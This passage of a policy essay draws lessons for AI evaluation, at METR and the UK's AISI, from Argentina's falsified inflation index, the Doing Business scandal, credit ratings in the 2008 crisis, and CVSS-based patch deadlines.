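The online index also followed official inflation in Brazil and Colombia. Because the method worked in four countries, the use of online prices is unlikely to explain the gap in the fifth, Argentina. There, the online index more than doubled over the period, while the official index rose 35 per cent. A wage tied to the official index would have lost about a third of its buying power in that supermarket.

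Cavallo tested other explanations for the gap between online and official inflation. He repeated the comparison using a second supermarket with richer customers, then only goods under price controls, then a basket of 45 basic foods that matched INDEC's own. The price of the basic basket rose 91 per cent online and 31 per cent in the official figures. His index covered only food, drink and household goods, which make up about half of Argentina's consumer price index by weight. The evidence of manipulation is strong for those categories, but the index didn't measure others, such as rents and bus fares.

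The official rate rose and fell with the online rate but at a much lower level, and Cavallo could closely reproduce the official index by taking a third of online inflation. He infers that someone altered the totals, which few people handled, and left the individual prices alone. That is plausible, though he had no access to INDEC's records.

The false index also distorted other statistics. Using online prices gives an extreme poverty rate of 6.69 per cent for early 2011, compared with the official 2.5 per cent. The government let the separate price measure used to calculate real GDP rise faster. Otherwise it would have had to report economic growth above 10 per cent for several years, which would not have been credible. Anyone who compared the two price measures could see that something was wrong.

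### How people stopped using the official figure

In February 2011 several economists received official letters that imposed large fines and threatened them with prison if they kept publishing their own inflation estimates. Most gave in. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, then published an average of private estimates. MercoPress (2013) calls it the "congressional index" and reports that trade unions collected supermarket prices themselves for wage negotiations. In 2012 The Economist dropped INDEC's figures and switched to an online index from PriceStats, a company that grew out of Cavallo's project. The government itself raised the minimum wage by about 25 per cent in both 2011 and 2012, which is much closer to Cavallo's inflation rate than to its own.

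The official inflation figure had considerable legal backing. INDEC was the national statistics institute, the government could fine publishers of rival estimates, and the IMF's Articles of Agreement, a treaty, oblige members to supply price indices. Legal force could keep the figure in use for inflation-linked bonds and silence some competitors, but it couldn't make investors or unions believe it.

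The SDDS was little help, because it leaves responsibility for accuracy with the subscriber. A government can keep to its publication calendar while publishing a false index. The IMF instead acted under the treaty. On 1 February 2013, six years after the takeover of INDEC, its board censured Argentina for supplying inaccurate inflation and GDP data, the first time it had censured any member. If Argentina had continued to supply inaccurate data, it could have lost access to IMF loans and later its voting rights.

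Argentina introduced a new price index in February 2014, according to IPRIS, a Portuguese research institute. After Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015, his government suspended the index for several months, rebuilt INDEC and resumed publication in June 2016. The IMF lifted its censure that November. The censure may have prompted the 2014 index, but the change of government probably did more to repair the statistics. Cavallo's rival website, Inflación Verdadera, stopped publishing an Argentine index in February 2018.

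### The end of the Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's Doing Business report also failed, even though governments did not grade themselves in it. From 2003 the Bank published estimates of the time, money and paperwork needed to do things such as start a company or get a building permit. Local lawyers and other specialists answered questions about a standard imaginary firm. By the end, the Bank was ranking 190 economies.

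Governments took the ranking seriously. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered officials to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018. Narendra Modi wanted India in the top 50, and it climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years. Some of the reforms surely helped businesses, since a slow company registry delays new firms. But the Bank mostly measured rules as they applied to one hypothetical firm in one or two cities. The economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett found in 2015 that the times firms reported for completing procedures differed greatly both from the legal times and between firms in the same country. A government could therefore improve its rank without most firms noticing a change.

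The World Bank suspended its Doing Business report in August 2020 after staff raised concerns about altered data. A review found irregularities in the figures for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The 2018 edition had ranked China 78th when it should have been 85th. In September 2021 WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the Bank, reported that staff had changed China's data under pressure from the Bank's leadership while the Bank was seeking more capital from its member countries, including China. The Bank closed Doing Business that month. Kristalina Georgieva, who had been the Bank's chief executive and by then led the IMF, disputed the findings about her, and the IMF's board kept her in office after its own inquiry.

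A panel of academics had separately objected that the Bank sold advice to governments on improving their rank. The successor, Business Ready, also surveys firms about their actual experience and has no overall ranking.

### Which safeguards AI statistics have

AI statistics have no close counterpart to the release calendar. METR and the AI companies publish when they choose. New models don't appear on a schedule, but AISI could promise to publish a trend estimate on a fixed day each quarter, using the models it had tested by then. It could also disclose who sees the figures before publication. If British ministers were using an unpublished estimate when they gave businesses a four-month doubling time, the IMF's rules would have required the government to disclose that they had early access.

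Revision policy is better. METR published old and new values together in January 2026, as a good statistics office would, but advance notice would also have helped users. With a month's warning, the second International AI Safety Report could have waited for the new values or at least mentioned that they were coming.

Insulation from those being measured is the weakest of the four safeguards. Like INDEC after 2007, a company that reports how much of its research AI leads is under the control of the party being measured, although nobody has shown that Anthropic or OpenAI falsified anything. An outside evaluator is better, but it may still want something from those it measures. The World Bank wanted capital from countries it ranked, and METR wants access from companies it assesses. Doing Business ended because staff reported what they had seen, so protecting whistleblowers inside AI companies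 and evaluators may matter as much as formal independence.

Rival measurement worked best in Argentina, because supermarkets put their prices online, where software abroad could collect them without anyone's permission. Outsiders can similarly run their own tests on released AI models. They have no such access to a model that a company uses only in-house, so they have to judge the company's progress later and indirectly, from the models it sells.

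## Private ratings written into public rules

The World Bank ranked governments from which it wanted money. Credit rating agencies have a more direct conflict of interest, because the borrowers they rate pay their fees. US regulators began using these ratings widely in their rules in 1975, and Congress ordered federal agencies to remove them in 2010. The US government also used a private score for software flaws to set deadlines for fixing them, but later stopped, even though nobody had corrupted the score.

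### What a credit rating claims

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. S&P's ratings mainly rank borrowers by the likelihood of default, while Moody's also considers how much lenders would lose in a default. The highest grade is triple-A, and the lowest that counts as investment grade is BBB− (Baa3 at Moody's). The agencies don't promise a fixed probability of default for each grade, and a rating isn't a forecast of a bond's price.

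In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, began using credit ratings to decide how much capital brokers needed. To allow for a fall in the value of a broker's bonds, the SEC deducts a percentage of their value when it calculates the broker's capital. It allowed a smaller deduction if at least two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" had rated a bond investment grade. In later versions of the rule, the deduction for an ordinary corporate bond was 15 per cent without that grade and at most 9 per cent with it. For a broker holding $100 million of these bonds, the grade reduced the capital needed by at least $6 million.

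The SEC didn't define the new term, and its staff decided which agencies qualified, starting with Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Other regulators then used the same agencies' ratings in rules for banks and money market funds. Law professor Frank Partnoy argues that the agencies were now selling a "regulatory license" as well as information. A borrower had reason to pay for a high grade even if investors doubted it, because the grade affected whether they could legally hold the borrower's debt and how much capital they needed against it.

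Until about 1970, credit rating agencies sold their ratings to investors. They then switched to charging borrowers, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Everyone could now see the ratings for free, but a borrower that disliked one agency's rating could take its next bond to another. The threat of losing business was greatest in mortgage securities, where a few investment banks regularly brought the agencies large deals.

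### How triple-A mortgage securities failed

A bank makes a mortgage security by pooling thousands of home loans and selling claims on the repayments. It divides the claims into tranches, and the lowest tranche takes the first losses. The top tranche can be much safer than the average loan, but only if the loans don't all default together.

An agency could estimate the average loan's risk correctly and still be badly wrong about a tranche if it missed the risk of loans failing together. For example, a pool might hold 100 equal loans, each with a 10 per cent chance of a total loss, and have a top tranche that loses money only if more than 20 fail. If the loans fail independently, the tranche has about a 0.08 per cent chance of losing money. But there might be a one in ten chance that house prices fall across the country, with each loan having a 40 per cent chance of failing if they do and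 about a 6.7 per cent chance if they don't. The average loan's risk is still 10 per cent, but the tranche's chance of losing money is now also about 10 per cent, more than 100 times higher.

Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. Many of the CDOs held tranches of mortgage securities. The commission explains that tranches rated below triple-A could be hard to sell, and that CDOs created new demand for them. Rating agencies gave triple-A ratings to most of what the CDOs issued, which made sense only if those lower-rated tranches were unlikely to fail together.

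Moody's gave triple-A, its top rating, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities in those years. Only six private American companies had that rating in early 2010. According to the commission's final report, Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

Losses on triple-A mortgage securities were much smaller, however, than one would expect from the downgrades. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found in 2018 that these securities had lost 2.3 per cent on average by 2013. That is still poor for the safest possible grade, and CDOs lost far more.

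Because legal rules relied on ratings, the downgrades themselves did harm. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) reports that S&P downgraded, or warned it might downgrade, over 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs on one day in January 2008. Downgrades triggered sales of securities that had lost investment grade. When a regulator ties many firms' obligations to one number, an error in that number affects all of them, and a change in it may make them all sell at once.

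### How much the fees explain

The subcommittee concluded that inaccurate triple-A ratings were "a key cause of the financial crisis", HousingWire reports. It also released internal documents showing that Moody's and S&P had not heeded their own warnings about the mortgage market, according to Insurance Journal (2011). These documents are better evidence of a conflict of interest than the bad ratings alone, which could have been honest mistakes.

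Moody's gave a more innocent explanation. Weill (2010), in *Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, told the commission that in early 2007 the company believed the mortgage securities it rated had enough protection against losses. He ran the team that monitored those ratings at the time. Many banks had bought the same securities with their own money, so Moody's was not alone in its optimism.

The agencies' better record on ordinary debt also suggests that fees weren't the only cause, because companies pay for their ratings too. In S&P's long-run data, roughly 0.3 per cent of triple-A companies defaulted within five years, compared with about 1.5 per cent of BBB companies and about one in six of those rated B. Ratings of government debt have also generally put safer borrowers above riskier ones. The ranking was useful despite serious failures such as Enron, which kept its investment grade until four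 days before it filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

Two differences probably explain most of the contrast. The agencies had rated companies through many recessions, but their mortgage models had never been tested by a national fall in house prices on this scale. An agency also had more to lose by offending an investment bank, which could take away a whole line of business, than by offending a manufacturer, which was one small customer. The fees gave the agencies a reason not to search thoroughly for faults in new models that few outsiders could test.

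### Removing ratings from federal rules

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 told every federal agency to find the places where its rules relied on credit ratings, remove them and substitute another standard of creditworthiness. Regulators replaced the ratings with several different things:

- National banks must judge for themselves whether a bond is investment grade, meaning that the risk of default is low and they expect full and timely repayment.
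- Brokers can use their own written procedures to decide whether a bond carries minimal credit risk.
- Bank capital rules use the OECD's country risk classifications for most foreign government debt, and a formula for securitised loans that takes account of late payments and how much loss the lower tranches can absorb.

These standards are less vulnerable to a single rating agency's mistake, but they are harder to enforce, because two banks can reach different conclusions about the same bond and an examiner has to assess the reasoning of both. Banks may still consult ratings, and a small bank with few analysts will probably rely on them. Dodd-Frank's instruction doesn't apply to state insurance regulators, who still use ratings for many corporate bonds.

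Insurance Journal notes that the act did little to change who pays the agencies. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new structured security, so that banks could no longer choose one, but the final act asked the SEC to study the idea first. The subcommittee later suggested that the SEC rank agencies by accuracy. The government now relied less on ratings itself, but it had not removed the conflict of interest that made them suspect.

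### Scoring the Heartbleed flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns answers to a few questions about a software flaw into a number from 0 to 10. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international nonprofit, owns and maintains it. FIRST's specification for version 3.1 defines a base score for the flaw's permanent qualities. Users can then adjust that score for factors that change over time and for their own systems.

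Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers disclosed in April 2014, let anyone on the internet read parts of a vulnerable server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. The answers for Heartbleed in version 3.1 are as follows.

| Question | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| From where can an attacker reach the flaw? | Over a network | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
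| What access rights does the attacker need first? | None | 0.85 |
| Does another user have to do something? | No | 0.85 |
| How much secret information can leak? | High | 0.56 |
| Can the attacker change data? | No | 0 |
| Can the attacker put the system out of action? | No | 0 |

An eighth question asks whether the damage spreads beyond the component with the flaw. For Heartbleed the answer is no, so the simpler version of the formula applies:

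Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0)] = 3.60

The sum is 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and those from 9.0 are "critical".

The constants come from expert judgement, not data on attacks. NIST (2022) tested the equation and found that it closely reproduced the opinions of the system's maintainers. Such opinions can change. Attackers couldn't choose which part of the memory Heartbleed let them read, so analysts using version 2 treated the leak as partial and scored it only 5.0, or "medium". Version 3 rates a leak as high if the leaked information is serious enough, such as a private encryption key.

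None of the questions is about whether anyone is using the flaw, so Heartbleed's base score is the same for a server under attack as for one that attackers never find.

### From an advisory council to federal deadlines

In 2003, security companies each rated flaws in their own way. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), a group of mostly business leaders that advises the US president, commissioned a common system. NIAC's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2004) lists contributors from Cisco, Microsoft, Symantec and eBay, among others, so some of them helped design a scale for rating flaws in their own employers' products. The contributors made the method open so that anyone could apply it.

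In a letter to President George W. Bush that November, NIAC (2004) recommended that all federal agencies use the system and that the government help find it a permanent home. By September 2005 FIRST was its custodian, according to Cisco. The government's National Vulnerability Database adopted the scores that year. *Federal flaw database commits to grading system* (2005) reports that some software makers hesitated because they feared liability if attackers caused expensive damage using a flaw the makers had given a low score. In *The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)* (2007), NIST, which runs the database, explained how federal agencies could apply the scores.

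The scores were only advice until binding operational directives, which civilian federal agencies must obey, gave them legal effect. In 2015 the body that later became the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) found that agencies sometimes took 200 to 300 days to repair flaws, and gave them 30 days to repair critical ones on internet-connected systems. CISA's *BOD 19-02*, issued in 2019, shortened this to 15 days and added a 30-day deadline for high-severity flaws. Under this directive, Heartbleed would have had a 30-day deadline with a score of 7.5 and none with a score of 5.0.

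The deadlines did some good. CISA reports that after the first directive, agencies left substantially fewer critical flaws open for more than 30 days. A crude number can be useful when flaws would otherwise go unfixed for most of a year.

### Why CISA turned to a list of attacks

Too many flaws scored highly. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021) counts 18,358 new flaws in 2020, of which 10,342, or 56 per cent, were rated high or critical, which meant about 28 urgent repairs a day. Yet attackers were publicly known to have used only about 4 per cent of all known flaws, including some with medium or low scores.

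The same figures show that the deadlines were often too long. Of the flaws they exploited, attackers used 42 per cent on the day of disclosure, half within two days and three-quarters within 28 days, so an agency that met every 30-day deadline could still have been too late for most of them.

Other researchers had also found that scores were a poor guide to attacks. Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci concluded in 2014 that fixing flaws simply because they had high scores was no better than choosing at random. Scores did slightly better in FIRST's own data, which covered about 139,000 flaws in October 2023, when attackers used 2.8 per cent of them. Fixing everything scored 7 or above would have meant repairing 57 per cent of the flaws to catch 82 per cent of those attacked, and attackers used only about 4 per cent of the flaws with those scores. FIRST's separate system for predicting attacks could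 catch 63 per cent of the attacked flaws while selecting fewer than 3 per cent of all flaws.

The scoring system also rates each flaw separately. NIAC deliberately left combinations of flaws out of it in 2004. In 2021 attackers combined four flaws in Microsoft Exchange servers, using one to get in and others to gain more control.

On 3 November 2021 CISA launched its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue with 290 entries. Under CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a flaw goes on the list if it has an official identifier and a clear remedy, and if reliable evidence shows that someone has attacked it. Agencies normally had two weeks to fix a new entry, or six months if the flaw's identifier dated from before 2021. The directive had no penalties for missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

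The list made priorities much clearer. CISA's slide presentation *Binding Operational Directive 22-01* compares 56,342 flaws rated high or critical with 787 on the list in July 2022. But if attackers had used 4 per cent of the more than 160,000 flaws then in the national database, that would be about 6,400, so the list probably left out many of them. CISA also adds a flaw only after an attack, so the list can't help the first victim.

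### The end of score-based deadlines

CISA kept the score-based deadlines alongside the list until 10 June 2026, when it issued a new directive. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets deadlines by four questions:

- Can the public internet reach the system?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list?
- Can an attacker automate every step?
- Would a successful attacker gain partial or total control?

The directive revokes both earlier directives, ExecutiveGov reports. Deadlines run from three to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy, and some low-risk flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. In August, a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database got a three-day deadline, while another flaw, useful only to an attacker already inside the machine, got two weeks (ComplianceHub.Wiki, 2026).

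The last two questions resemble parts of CVSS, so CISA still considers severity. But it no longer combines the answers into one score, which could rank a severe flaw that nobody was exploiting above a moderate one under attack. CISA (2026) also warned that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attack.

The government had meanwhile cut back its own scoring. NIST (2026) announced in April that submissions to the national database had risen 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and that it could no longer analyse every flaw. It also stopped routinely adding its own score when the organisation that submitted a flaw had already scored it. That organisation often made the faulty software, so the public loses a second opinion where there may be a conflict of interest. FIRST's rules offer some protection. They require anyone who publishes a score to publish the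 answers behind it too, so an outsider who disagrees with an answer can recalculate the score in a minute.

### Two different ways to fail

Credit rating agencies had a reason to give inaccurate ratings because borrowers paid their fees. The vulnerability score usually measured reasonably well how much damage a flaw could do, but CISA used it to set deadlines, which required a different judgment about which flaws to fix first. More honest scoring would have improved the credit ratings but barely improved the deadlines.

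FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns readers in a section headed "CVSS Base Score (CVSS-B) Measures Severity, not Risk". In its 2004 report, NIAC acknowledged that the system couldn't track continuing attacks, and recommended that agencies adjust scores for their own circumstances. But NIAC also described the result as a measure of "overall severity and risk", so some of the confusion between severity and risk was there from the start. CISA had a practical reason to use the unadjusted score, since it didn't know the circumstances of every agency.

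Credit ratings had the second problem too. The SEC used ratings, which are opinions about whether a borrower will repay, to estimate how far a bond's price might fall. But the price can collapse long before the borrower misses a payment.

### Who pays AI evaluators and who lets them in

The AI evaluators that governments quote most don't charge the companies they assess, which puts them in a better position than the rating agencies on fees. METR relies mainly on donations, though it accepts free computing credits. Taxpayers fund AISI.

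AISI and METR still need a company's consent to test an unreleased model. A developer could use access the way banks used fees and admit only the evaluators it likes. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from AISI and agreed to let METR staff work inside the company. This doesn't show that Anthropic was seeking a more lenient evaluator, and METR had publicly disagreed with its risk reports. But a voluntary arrangement would not stop a company from choosing its evaluators for their leniency.

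Neither METR's time horizon nor AISI's cyber series triggers a legal duty, and the EU's threshold is based on the compute used to train a model. Developers therefore have less to gain from influencing a test result than banks had from a triple-A rating. That would change if a law required an outside evaluator's approval before a company could sell a model. If the company also chose and paid the evaluator, lawmakers would have recreated the rating agencies' incentives. They could avoid most of that problem by having a public body assign the evaluator, even if the company still paid the fee. The Senate proposed this arrangement for structured securities in 2010.

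The vulnerability score's problem already exists in AI. AISI's test on the simulated network Zero Energy measured what two models could do without safeguards or human defenders, so it measured severity rather than the likelihood of an attack. An official who treats the result as a probability repeats the mistake behind CISA's deadlines.

Copying CISA's list of known attacks would solve only part of the problem. A record of AI-assisted attacks would help show which abilities criminals use. Most organisations can repair a software flaw after someone else has been the first victim. But if a model helped someone release a dangerous biological virus, the first entry on the list could be a catastrophe. Governments therefore need capability tests before there is any record of harm.

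CISA's four questions are a better template. An AI regulator could ask separately whether a model can do a dangerous task, whether anyone can download it, how long its safeguards hold against specialists trying to bypass them, and how many people have access. AISI already publishes results on the first and third questions. If a model then faced strict duties, its developer could see which answer led to them and contest it or fix the problem, which is much harder with a single score.
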